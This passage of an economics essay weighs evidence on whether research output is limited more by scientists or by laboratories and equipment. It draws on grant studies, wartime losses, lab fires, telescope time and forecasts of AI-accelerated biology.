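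Funding the next few thousand NIH applicants should produce about as much as funding many of the current winners, because reviewers can probably tell a strong proposal from a weak one but can't reliably rank the strong ones. Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that better review scores predicted more papers, citations and patents. But when Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with scores in the top fifth, they found that the scores predicted later productivity very poorly. With a success rate of 13%, NIH now rejects many applications from that top fifth.

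Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found similar evidence when they compared scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant early in their careers. Narrowly missing raised the chance of leaving the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Those who missed but stayed published about as many papers over the next ten years as the winners, and their papers had more impact. The less determined may have left, which would raise the average of the rest, but in the study's analysis this did not explain the whole difference. With or without this effect, NIH was turning down people who could do excellent work.

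The evidence therefore supports the view that there were too many scientists for the available posts and grants, at least until the early 2010s. It does not support the claim that an extra scientist with a normal budget would add nothing. It also does not show what an extra scientist would add without that budget, because a grant pays for the scientist, the postdoc and the mice together.

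## What happened when universities lost scientists and when they lost laboratories

Comparing universities doesn't separate the effect of scientists from that of laboratories any better than studying grants does. Suppose one department has 20 scientists, 20 good instruments and 60 papers a year, and another has 10 scientists, 10 good instruments and 20 papers. The first has twice as much of both, so the comparison can't show which accounts for the extra papers. Real departments differ in the same way, because able people win money for equipment and good equipment attracts more able people. Some of the spending is also a result of success, because funders give more to departments that have already done well.

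Economists therefore look for events that took away a department's scientists or its laboratories, but not both, for reasons unrelated to the department's quality. Such events are rare, and many are disasters.

### Dismissals and bombs

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Göttingen, then perhaps the best place in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. About a decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. This damage was also uneven, since a raid on a city could destroy the chemistry institute and miss the physics institute down the street.

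Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to study physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria between 1926 and 1980. He compared departments that had lost many scientists or much of their facilities with those that had lost little or nothing. A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the department did not recover. A 10% loss of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but the effect had faded by about 1961.

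A standard deviation measures how widely output varies. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile, and a drop of 0.05 would move it to the 48th. Over the decades to 1980, the affected departments lost in total 33.5% of their publications to the dismissals and 5.7% to the bombing.

Losing a star scientist did far more damage than losing an average one, because stars attract other successful scientists. The damage lasted partly because the best candidates no longer wanted to come. Departments could usually fill an empty post, but the weaker scientists they hired were less likely to attract strong ones later. In an earlier study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found that the scientists who stayed published about as much as before, even when they had lost excellent colleagues.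 The departments therefore seem to have declined mainly through later hiring, rather than because the remaining scientists had fewer good colleagues to talk to.

Training suffered too. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) describes research showing that doctoral students had worse careers if their department had lost leading mathematicians.

### What a four-to-one ratio can show

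Losing 10% of scientists reduced output four times as much as losing 10% of facilities. In the first section's output formula, a small percentage change in an input affects output in proportion to that input's weight, if the two inputs start out balanced. The four-to-one ratio therefore gives scientists a weight of 0.8 and facilities a weight of 0.2.

But we can't tell from small losses how easily one input replaces the other. With these weights, a 10% loss of facilities would reduce output by 2.1% at an elasticity of 1 and by 2.2% at an elasticity of 0.5. No historical study could detect that difference, although the first section showed that the two elasticities give very different results when thinking increases a hundredfold. Waldinger's estimates are good evidence that those departments depended heavily on their scientists, but they help little in predicting what a vast increase in thinking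 would do.

That the effect of the bombing faded is also only weak evidence that laboratories add little, because it mostly shows that governments with enough money could replace them. Waldinger's first observation after the war is from 1950, when universities had already had five years to make repairs, so the immediate effect of the bombing was probably larger than 0.05. The same problem affects the dismissals, because his first observation after 1933 is from 1940. But leading scientists, such as the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom Göttingen lost, are harder to replace in a few years than facilities are.

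Including mathematicians, who need only an office and a library, also lowers the average effect of losing facilities. Most physicists of the 1930s used much cheaper equipment than physicists do now. The weight on laboratories may be well above 0.2 in a modern field that depends on particle accelerators or colonies of engineered mice.

The war in Ukraine is a more recent but much rougher comparison. Ganguli and Waldinger found that the country's top 100 universities published 7,857 papers in 2022, down almost 10% from 8,709 in 2021. The war had damaged buildings at 22 of those universities. Of 535 leading scientists, 5.4% had published with a foreign affiliation since the invasion, while survey and official estimates of emigration among all researchers range from 10% to 19%.

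Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that the loss of people and of international cooperation caused most of the decline, and that damage to buildings has so far had only a minor effect. This is plausible but hard to establish so early. Many papers published in 2022 reported experiments from before the invasion. Power cuts can also stop experiments in undamaged buildings, and scientists who have joined the army can't use their laboratories even if these are intact.

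### Equipment that nobody sells

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed equipment and materials in two laboratories doing cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

Specialised equipment here means instruments and materials that scientists make or collect themselves for a particular line of research, such as a home-built microscope, a mouse bred to develop a certain disease or a collection of rare specimens. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) call this specialised capital in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*. Generic equipment is everything a laboratory can buy, along with the rooms that house it.

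To measure the effect of losing each kind, Baruffaldi and Gaessler searched news archives, accident records and other sources for fires, floods, break-ins and technical failures at research institutions. They found 296 events, and surveyed scientists to fill in many of the missing details. They excluded events that caused little damage, killed or injured scientists, or resulted from a scientist's obvious carelessness, as well as events where they couldn't identify the laboratories. This left 102 events between 1980 and 2012 that damaged the laboratories of 244 scientists in the sample.

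They matched each of these laboratory heads with a similar one at another institution, using field, career length, past publications and the rank of the university, for a total of 488 people. The two groups published at almost the same rate before the accidents. Afterwards the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or about 0.6 fewer a year, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. Only scientists whose accident happened by 2002 have a full 20 years of data, so the estimates for the last few years of that period are less certain than the overall average.

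The next table shows changes in publications weighted by the standing of the journal. By this measure the average loss was 18%.

| Laboratory heads | Change in weighted publications | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| In the same department, but with no damage | +8% | No |
| Damage under $100,000 | −8% | No |
| Damage of $100,000 to $1 million | −20% | Yes |
| Damage of $1 million to $10 million | −26% | Yes |
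| Damage of $10 million or more | −21% | Only weakly |
| Lost only generic equipment | −6% | No |
| Lost at least some specialised equipment | −24% | Yes |

The first row is important because nearby colleagues went through the same fire or flood and heard the same bad news. If shock or damage to the department had caused the decline, they should have published less too.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler also looked at the order of authors. In most laboratory sciences, the person who did most of the work is listed first and the head of the laboratory last. The affected scientists published 18% fewer papers as last author, while their number of papers as first author did not clearly change. Baruffaldi and Gaessler take this as evidence that the scientists had lost equipment and not motivation. However, papers on which the scientists were neither first nor last author fell by 20%, which weakens the argument.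 Some of that fall could be because they no longer had a strain or a measurement to contribute, but some could be because they were discouraged and stopped helping.

### Why insurance money wasn't enough

Scientists who lost only generic equipment, the kind available from many suppliers, were less productive for a year or two and then roughly caught up. Insurance companies, universities and relief funds often paid for replacements. In laboratories that lost only this kind of equipment and were among the oldest third, weighted publications rose by more than 60%. That figure comes from a small subgroup and is probably too high, but a scientist could plausibly benefit from replacing a 25-year-old centrifuge with a new one.

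Specialised equipment takes time to replace as well as money. Baruffaldi and Gaessler use a model in which scientists divide their time between building specialised equipment and producing results:

specialised equipment gained per year = i × G

results per year = (1 − i) × F × H^q

Here i is the share of time spent on building, G is the quality of the generic equipment, F is how promising the topic is, H is the stock of specialised equipment, and q is how much that stock matters. G declines as technology advances, and F declines as the topic is exhausted.

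Suppose q is 0.5, F stays at 1, and a young scientist with new generic equipment (G = 1) spends four years building. H reaches 4, and the scientist can then produce 4^0.5 = 2 results a year. Years later, when G has fallen to 0.5, a fire destroys everything home-made. Another four years of building brings H only to 2, which gives 1.4 results a year. The scientist has lost four years of results, then produces 29% less than before and has fewer years left to benefit from another round of building.

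A fire can also free a scientist from an exhausted topic. Someone who has built up specialised equipment over 15 years has good reason to keep using it, even if another topic is now more promising. After a fire, they would have to start again on either topic. Among scientists who lost specialised equipment, weighted publications fell by 33% for those with newer laboratories and by 16% for those with older ones. Those with older laboratories also used more new keywords in their papers, which suggests that they had changed topics.

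These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result. Although accidents are close to random, the type of equipment in a laboratory isn't, and older laboratories usually belong to more senior people with better access to money. Fewer than 10% of the laboratories lost only specialised equipment. Most of those that lost specialised equipment also lost generic equipment, so some of their greater decline may come from greater damage. But about a third of the laboratories with damage of at least $100,000 lost only generic equipment, so the type of equipment lost doesn't simply reflect the size of the fire.

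### Why bombed departments recovered

Waldinger found that departments recovered from the loss of facilities, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that individual scientists did not. Baruffaldi and Gaessler argue that both results can be true because one concerns departments and the other individuals. A department can replace generic equipment with better models, and it can also replace its people. When a chemist who lost a life's work in 1944 retires, the successor brings a new research programme that doesn't depend on the lost equipment.

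Retirement alone was probably too slow to explain the apparent recovery of Waldinger's bombed departments. If laboratory heads serve for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, just over half of those who were there in 1945 would have left by 1961. A permanent loss of 24% per person would still have left the department with a loss of 11%. The bombed departments seem to have recovered more than that, perhaps because more of their equipment was generic, the war had caused unusually high turnover, or rebuilding brought improvements. A loss of 11% could also be hard to detect among so few departments.

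Waldinger's result is more relevant to a university planning its next 30 years, which can recover from a fire if it can still attract good people. But the loss of a specialised laboratory may well be permanent for a scientist aged 45.

Neither study directly measures the marginal product of laboratory capacity. Baruffaldi and Gaessler know roughly what each accident destroyed, but not how much of it insurance, colleagues and new grants later replaced. If a laboratory lost half its capacity and soon replaced most of it, a 16% fall in output would be large relative to the capacity still missing. If it never replaced any, the same fall would suggest that scientists can work around damaged laboratories fairly well.

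### A shortage of mice

A fire can also disrupt laboratories hundreds of miles away by cutting off their supplies. In 1989 the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, was the world's largest breeder of research mice and sold more than two million a year to over 11,000 scientists. On 10 May a fire destroyed several of its breeding rooms and killed about 400,000 mice. Production fell to 41% of capacity and did not fully recover until mid-1991. The laboratory kept its founding stocks elsewhere, so it did not permanently lose any strains.

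The customers still had their staff, buildings and instruments, so the fire is an unusually clean test of the effect of losing one part of laboratory capacity. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) used the laboratory's archives to identify 43 mouse strains in short supply and 44 that remained available. Scientists published fewer papers on the scarce strains than on the others, and the difference lasted for several years after the supply recovered.

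This comparison exaggerates the loss to science if scientists switched strains. Suppose they would have published 100 papers on each group of strains, but they switch ten papers from the scarce group to the available one. The counts become 90 and 110, a gap of 20 papers, but the total is still 200.

Baruffaldi and colleagues therefore also followed about 100 US scientists who had ordered mice that were still unavailable in early 1990, and compared them with similar scientists in other countries. The US scientists published less, especially if they couldn't use another strain, and moved into topics new to them. These results are preliminary, and other changes in American biology around 1990 could have affected them. But they are consistent with the study of laboratory accidents, since experienced scientists with money and staff produced less when they couldn't get the right animals.

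The fire also complicates the distinction between generic and specialised equipment. Mice from a catalogue are generic, and laboratories could buy the same strains again two years later. But research on the scarce strains did not recover, probably because scientists had by then put their time into experiments on other animals. Even a temporary shortage of a generic input can change what scientists study if it lasts long enough for them to establish other lines of research.

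### When extra scientists arrived

These studies all measure the loss of scientists or equipment, but the collapse of the Soviet Union allowed economists to study an increase in the number of scientists. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States. The Soviet Union had been strong in only some areas of mathematics, so American mathematicians in those areas suddenly had many new rivals, while others had almost none.

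In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, Americans working in the fields where the Soviets were strongest became less productive. These Americans were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly successful paper. Borjas and Doran also found that the émigrés' papers made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, but found no evidence that the total had grown greatly.

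Mathematicians hardly need laboratories, so a shortage of equipment can't explain this. The likely reason is that the number of university posts didn't grow much. Suppose an area has 100 posts and each holder writes two papers a year. Then 20 newcomers, who each write three papers a year, take 20 of the posts. The original mathematicians' output falls from 200 papers to 160, while the total rises from 200 to 220. The area has attracted a fifth more people but produces only a tenth more papers, because 20 of the original mathematicians have left or stopped publishing.

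Some mathematicians therefore mostly replaced others, so this is a poor test of what an extra mathematician would add. American biomedicine had a similar shortage of posts. Counting papers may also hide some of the benefit, since leading journals publish a limited number of articles. If newcomers raise the standard, the same number of articles can contain better mathematics.

The scientists who fled Nazi Germany had a different effect on the United States. In a 2014 study, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new people entered those fields rather than because existing inventors became more productive. American industrial research was growing, so there was money and laboratory space for the newcomers. The two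 studies used different measures, but together they suggest that the benefit of extra scientists depends heavily on whether their field can expand.

### Closed laboratories in 2020

In the spring of 2020 universities closed most of their laboratories because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but scientists could still read, write and analyse data at home. That April, Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (2020). On average, these scientists reported spending 24% less time on research than before. The reported decline was 30% to 40% in laboratory-based fields such as chemistry and biology. Mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and economists reported the smallest declines.

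Many scientists in every field had children at home and worried about their health, so the difference between fields shows the effect of closed laboratories better than the overall decline does. But this difference measures working time, not discoveries. A chemist who spends April writing up old data can work full days and even publish more than usual that year, but will have nothing left to write up if the laboratory stays closed. The effect on results therefore appears late and grows the longer the closure lasts.

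A second survey, by Gao and colleagues, found that the time scientists spent on research had largely recovered by January 2021, but that they had started fewer new projects. This decline was similar across fields, so closed laboratories probably weren't its main cause. Scientists may have started fewer projects because they had fewer of the meetings and conversations in which projects begin. The pandemic is good evidence that bench scientists quickly lose working time without a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about how many discoveries the closures prevented.

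### Stars, average scientists and stored time

Waldinger's main result doesn't show that adding 10% more scientists raises output by as much as losing 10% reduces it, because the dismissed scientists were more productive than average. Suppose one member of a ten-person department writes 30 of its 60 papers a year. Losing that person halves the department's output, while hiring another scientist at the average level of the other nine would add fewer than four papers. An agency that funds more people usually adds scientists who just missed the last round, rather than scientists of Max Born's caliber.

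Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found in 2010 that when leading life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. But Azoulay and two colleagues later found that outsiders published more in the scientists' fields after the deaths. The outsiders may have stayed away before because the scientists and their close collaborators dominated those fields.

The losses in these studies are also local, and the effect on science as a whole is smaller wherever the scientists can move or others can do their work. Many of the dismissed German scientists continued to work in Britain or the United States, so the world lost less research than the affected departments did, where publications fell by 33.5%. If a flood ruins one laboratory, a rival may make the same discovery a year later.

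These events also don't fully separate the loss of scientists from the loss of laboratories. The strains that burned in Santa Cruz counted as laboratory equipment, but they were also the product of 14 years of a scientist's work. A dismissed physicist may have left behind an instrument that nobody else knew how to use. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's 16% therefore includes some lost intellectual work, and Waldinger's 0.2 standard deviations probably includes some lost laboratory capacity.

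Whether more thinking could help rebuild specialised equipment faster depends on what makes the work slow. Moving a mutation into a standard strain of mice traditionally takes about ten generations of breeding, or two and a half years, most of it spent waiting for animals to grow up and reproduce. Geneticists can cut this to about five generations by testing the young mice's DNA and breeding only from the best, but each generation still takes about three months.

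## Space telescopes: scarce observing time and a free archive

Nobody can add hours to the James Webb Space Telescope, whereas most laboratories can get another microscope or more mice if they have money and time. Webb's operators publish how many hours astronomers request and receive. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs science operations for Webb and the older Hubble Space Telescope. About once a year it invites proposals for each, and panels of astronomers pick the best.

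### Twelve hours requested for every hour approved

In Cycle 5, the latest Webb round with results, astronomers requested 99,782 hours and STScI approved 8,009, or one in 12.5 (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). A year has only 8,760 hours, so STScI could hardly have offered more. The only way it can get more out of that time is to run a second instrument while the first is observing, which gives extra pictures of the sky next to the target. STScI approved 1,000 hours of these second-instrument observations.

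The ratio has tripled in five years. Figures for the first four rounds are rounded.

| Round | Deadline | Proposals | Hours requested | Hours available | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | November 2020 | 1,200 | 24,500 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Cycle 2 | January 2023 | 1,600 | 35,000 | 5,000 | 7 |
| Cycle 3 | October 2023 | 1,900 | 50,000 | 5,500 | 9 |
| Cycle 4 | October 2024 | 2,400 | 78,000 | 8,500 | 9 |
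| Cycle 5 | October 2025 | 2,930 | 99,782 | 8,009 | 12.5 |

For Cycle 6, which closed to proposals on 30 September 2026, STScI (2026) expected to award up to 7,700 hours. If astronomers asked for as much time as the year before, they requested 13 hours for every hour available.

Most of the latest increase in requested time came from new applicants. Before disqualifications, the hours requested rose by 30% between Cycles 4 and 5, to the 101,751 reported in STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025). The number of scientists leading proposals rose by almost 17%, according to Gizmodo's *Everybody Wants a Piece of Webb*. On average, each therefore submitted about 5% more proposals and asked for about 6% more time per proposal.

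### What a queue for free time shows

Observing time is free to applicants, who only have to write a proposal. NASA spends roughly $187 million a year to operate Webb, or about $23,000 per approved hour. The average request was for 39 hours, which would cost about $900,000 at that rate. Many applicants would ask for less time, or not apply, if the money came from a budget they could spend on something else, so the ratio of 12.5 doesn't mean that astronomy needs twelve more Webbs.

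Astronomers also resubmit rejected proposals, which raises the ratio of hours requested to hours available. Suppose they think of new projects worth 16,000 hours each year, twice what is available, and resubmit 90% of the hours that STScI rejects. Annual requests will grow until they level off at 88,000 hours. At that point STScI rejects 80,000 hours a year, 72,000 of them return the next year, and 16,000 new ones join them. The ratio is then 11 to 1, although new projects need only twice the available time. If astronomers resubmitted half of the rejected hours, the ratio would settle at 3 to 1. These rates are invented, but they show that the ratio depends heavily on how much astronomers resubmit.

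Some requests also overlap. When two teams propose projects with very similar results, the panels may reject one as a poor use of the telescope, since granting both would add less to science than granting two unrelated requests of the same length.

But the queue also leaves out some demand, because the odds are so bad that some astronomers with good ideas don't apply and others trim their requests to look modest. The queue is still good evidence that observing time is scarce, but it doesn't measure how scarce.

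### How good were the rejected proposals?

The value of an extra hour of observing time depends on how good the best rejected proposals were, not on how many there were. In Cycle 5, the discussion panels graded all their proposals, then discussed and regraded only the top 30% to 35%. STScI asked them to rank proposals carefully until they had filled twice their allotted time. Reviewers had therefore discussed and ranked the projects that would have used the next 8,000 hours. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz write that many excellent proposals that reviewers liked were not selected.

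STScI has an interest in saying so, and the grades are relative, so some proposals will always be in the top third. Better evidence comes from checking whether reviewers agree. In 2018, Patat, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, studied about 15,000 proposals. He estimated that if one panel of six put a proposal in its top quarter, a second panel would do the same about 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. As with NIH grants, reviewers can recognise a strong proposal but struggle to rank the strong ones, so a different panel would probably have chosen a substantially different set of proposals.

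So the first extra hours would probably be worth nearly as much as the last hours STScI approved. The marginal product of observing time is high and probably falls slowly over the next several thousand hours. The grading gives no evidence that the hours at the bottom of the list are worth much.

*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many papers observing time produces. For Webb's early programmes, the typical yield so far is between 0.09 and 0.18 papers per hour, depending on the size of the programme, or one paper for every 6 to 11 hours. These figures are for accepted proposals, and they count a paper once for each programme whose data it uses. They will rise as astronomers continue to use the data.

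### Papers from other people's observations

Observations from both telescopes go into a public archive called MAST. By default, the team that proposed a smaller Webb programme has exclusive access to its data for 12 months, after which anyone can download them. The largest programmes usually have no exclusive period. In Cycle 5, data from 28% of the approved hours will become public immediately.

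Shaw and colleagues, who work at STScI, searched nearly 40 journals and classified each paper by whether its authors had been on the team that proposed the observations. They counted a paper as archival if none of its authors had been on the team, and as part-archival if it drew on several programmes and its authors had been on the team for only some of them.

Hubble was launched in 1990, and by 1998 other researchers were publishing more papers from its data than the original teams. Archival and part-archival papers now outnumber team papers by more than two to one or more than three to one, depending on which passage of the study is used. Their share has therefore risen from about half to between two-thirds and a little over three-quarters. Earlier research on Hubble and the Chandra X-ray telescope found that archival papers were just as common among well-cited papers as among papers overall.

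The number of papers by the original teams was roughly flat between 1999 and 2010, as one would expect if a fixed number of observing hours supports a fixed number of first analyses. It has risen since, but the rise may only reflect how papers are classified. Some programmes now have very large teams, and if one member reuses the data 15 years later with new colleagues, the result still counts as a team paper. The true archival share is therefore probably higher than the measured one.

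Archival research has grown faster with Webb than it did with Hubble. After about three years, Webb had produced one archival paper for every two team papers, according to the STScI Newsletter (2026). One reason is that STScI released data from some early programmes immediately. The typical early-release programme has led to 18 papers, compared with two for an ordinary programme.

### Why the archive loosens the limit

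Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* presents astronomy as a field that already has more hypotheses than it can test. The queue for Webb supports this, but astronomers can also test hypotheses with archived observations, without needing new telescope time. Unlike a mouse, which is used up in an experiment, a picture of a galaxy can be studied by a hundred people.

Hubble has now been observing for more than four times as long as it had by 1998, so its archive has grown several-fold, while the number of hours in a year has stayed the same. At least for questions that old data can answer, K in the first section's output formula is therefore the accumulated data. The limit on what extra thinking can achieve on those questions rises every year, even without a second Hubble.

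If three-quarters of Hubble papers are archival, opening the data has produced up to four times as many papers per observing hour as the original teams produced alone. The real gain is smaller, because the teams would have published more if nobody else could use their data. It is also hard to say how much of the growth is due to extra analysts, because the archive grew, astronauts installed better instruments, and the number of papers in astronomy's main journals rose more than fivefold in fifty years. Still, more people working with the archive did find more, and this is the closest the field comes to the test proposed in the first section, in which more people work with the same equipment.

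Money limits the analysis too. In Cycle 5, astronomers submitted 127 proposals to analyse existing data, and STScI accepted 16. Analysing the free data still meant paying salaries, so cheaper analysis would help immediately. Biomedical researchers have the same problem with grants.

In 2025 O'Ryan and Gómez, two researchers at the European Space Agency, used an AI tool to search about 100 million small images cut from Hubble's archive, more than any astronomer could look through by eye. In two to three days the tool found more than 1,300 odd-looking objects, such as colliding galaxies and galaxies whose gravity bends the light of others behind them. More than 800 of the objects had not appeared in any earlier paper.

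### When the archive runs out

Analysts show little sign of running out of new results to find in existing data, though they must eventually. New papers still use data from the International Ultraviolet Explorer, a satellite that stopped working in 1996. About 88% of Hubble's observing programmes up to mid-2022 had led to at least one paper, and roughly 900 had led to none. Some of those observations probably failed or found nothing, but others may just need somebody to look at them.

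The archive is limited mainly by the kinds of question it can answer. It contains only what somebody has already observed, at the wavelengths and exposure times they chose. It can't show a supernova that exploded last week or the atmosphere of a planet that nobody has observed. Images are good for reuse because they capture thousands of objects that the original team ignored. Spectra, which split light into its colours to reveal what an object is made of, often cover only the chosen target. Spectroscopy takes up 73% of the time in Webb's Cycle 5, so an hour of Webb data may be less reusable than an hour of Hubble images.

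Searching an archive also creates demand for new observations. Many of the 800 unfamiliar objects remain candidates until somebody takes a spectrum, and astronomers who want one have to apply for observing time. AI could therefore produce many more results from old data and also make observing time scarcer.

### Has AI lengthened the queue?

There is little evidence that language models have increased the number of proposals, even though they make proposals quicker to write. The ratio rose from 4 to 7 between the first two rounds, but Webb's first images, published in July 2022, are a much better explanation for that jump than ChatGPT, which was released less than two months before the second deadline. In Cycle 5, proposals per lead scientist rose by only about 5%. AI may also have helped newcomers to apply, such as those who find it hard to write in English. That would be part of the 17%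 rise in lead scientists, but nobody has measured the effect.

Rule violations don't show much about how many applicants used generative AI either, because most people who use a chatbot to polish a paragraph break no rule. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists five warnings over generative AI and no disqualifications among 2,930 proposals. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz do warn astronomers that the selection "is not a lottery". They add, as an anecdote, that the scientists who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted.

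The Cycle 6 rules allow people to use AI but restrict how they use it. According to STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, applicants must name the tool and describe what they did with it. STScI will disqualify those who don't, and any proposal that cites invented references. It can also reject sets of proposals with nearly the same team, goals and targets. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality.

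*Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment at ESO on how ChatGPT might disrupt the reviewing and grading of proposals. *Usage of Artificial Intelligence by ESO Telescope Users* reports that some users surveyed in March 2025 wanted ESO to ban AI from proposals altogether. Other facilities have responded to growing demand, whatever its cause, by making applicants review each other's proposals or by testing partial lotteries, according to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation*. Making applicants review has the advantage that the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals.

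More proposals would do little for astronomy even if they were as good as the present ones. Suppose proposal quality follows a bell curve and reviewers judge it perfectly. If STScI accepts the best 8%, the average accepted proposal is 1.9 standard deviations better than the average submission. If the number of proposals doubles and it accepts the best 4%, that rises only to 2.2. Reviewers' mistakes would shrink this gain, and so would weaker proposals. Language models may well produce weaker ones. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a study of American grant applications linked the models to less original ideas.

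### A new synchrotron in Oxfordshire

Scientists also queue for shared synchrotrons, which drive electrons around a ring to produce intense X-rays that reveal the structure of proteins, batteries or ancient paint. Britain's Diamond Light Source, which opened in Oxfordshire in 2007, cost £380 million. Its beam time is free to scientists who win a competition for it and publish their results, according to Harwell Campus' *Diamond Light Source*.

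A new machine lets economists see what happens when capacity increases. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used academic publications to trace related research around Diamond, in Oxfordshire. They compared the area with the site that came second, near Manchester, rather than with the rest of the country, because the government may have chosen a place where science was already growing. According to What Works Growth's *Where top science gets done*, the new machine led scientists close to Diamond to produce more related research, and the increase came from new scientists rather than existing ones who had moved there.

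The runner-up site is an imperfect comparison because Britain's previous synchrotron stood there until it closed in 2008, so part of the difference could be a loss near Manchester rather than a gain near Diamond. The study also measures where research happens, not how much Diamond added to British science as a whole. Still, new equipment brought in new scientists, which fits the view that scientists and equipment are complements. The study also suggests that being nearby helps, even though scientists anywhere in the country can apply for beam time. A Hubble image is equally useful anywhere, but a synchrotron user usually has to bring or send a sample, and may need several attempts to prepare one that works.

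## Biology and medicine: the forecast of a century's progress in ten years

Biologists have to test a new drug in mice, and later in patients, to learn whether it shrinks tumours, because existing records can't show this. Yet AI companies make their boldest promises about biology. Amodei forecasts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

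The forecast's 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct people and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Results from weaker systems therefore can't refute the forecast, but they can test its assumptions about biology.

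### What holds intelligence back

Amodei applies the idea of marginal product to intelligence itself. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks what very intelligent machines would run out of. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
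- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very intelligent machine could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** These include the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **The laws of physics.**

In biology, he expects the first three limits to matter most, and human constraints to matter too once a drug reaches clinical trials. He accepts that the limits would hold AI back severely at first, but expects all except the laws of physics to loosen, because AI could invent ways around them. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data.

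He also expects AI to go far beyond analysing data and act as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, has people or robots carry them out and invents new methods.

He bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on the history of major discoveries. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from discoveries made about once a year, usually tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He gives three reasons to think more talent would produce many more such discoveries. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier, and successful projects often began with little money.

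Amodei adds that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

### Would more talent have found CRISPR sooner?

The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. In 1987 Japanese biologists noticed a repeated pattern in the DNA of a bacterium. In 2005 three groups realised that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Two years later, experiments on yogurt bacteria confirmed that CRISPR protected them from viruses, and in 2012 biologists showed that they could program the system to cut DNA of their choice. A cleverer reader of the data might have saved several years, but nobody could have matched the DNA to viruses before other scientists had sequenced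 enough of them, and the later steps needed experiments.

Repeated success isn't clear evidence of skill either, because a successful biologist usually has more money, more staff and a laboratory full of specialised equipment. The study of laboratory accidents found that scientists publish much less when they lose that equipment. People also remember the cheap projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, which weakens the point about small budgets.

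Suppose major discoveries drive half of all progress in biology and AI makes them ten times as frequent, while the rest of biology stays the same. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If they are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it moves only 1.8 times as fast. Medicine is probably closer to the second case, because a new tool helps patients only after somebody has used it to develop and test a treatment. The first CRISPR treatment won approval in late 2023, 11 years after the 2012 experiment.

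Other critics make similar points. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that discoveries also need instruments, institutions and real-world data, and that mice need time to reproduce. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei, emphasizes faster experiments and better measurements.

Some readers of Amodei's essay think he is too cautious. In comments on the online forum LessWrong, several ask why AI would stop at the level of the best humans, and one expects robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a more intelligent system would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. But it also accepts, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster might not invent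 things a thousand times faster.

### Stages and weak links

Agrawal and colleagues advise readers to discount forecasts by the heads of AI companies, because optimism helps them raise money. Their formula from the first section multiplies productivity at four stages of research, from generating questions to testing. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. They also expect human judgment to remain necessary for about ten years.

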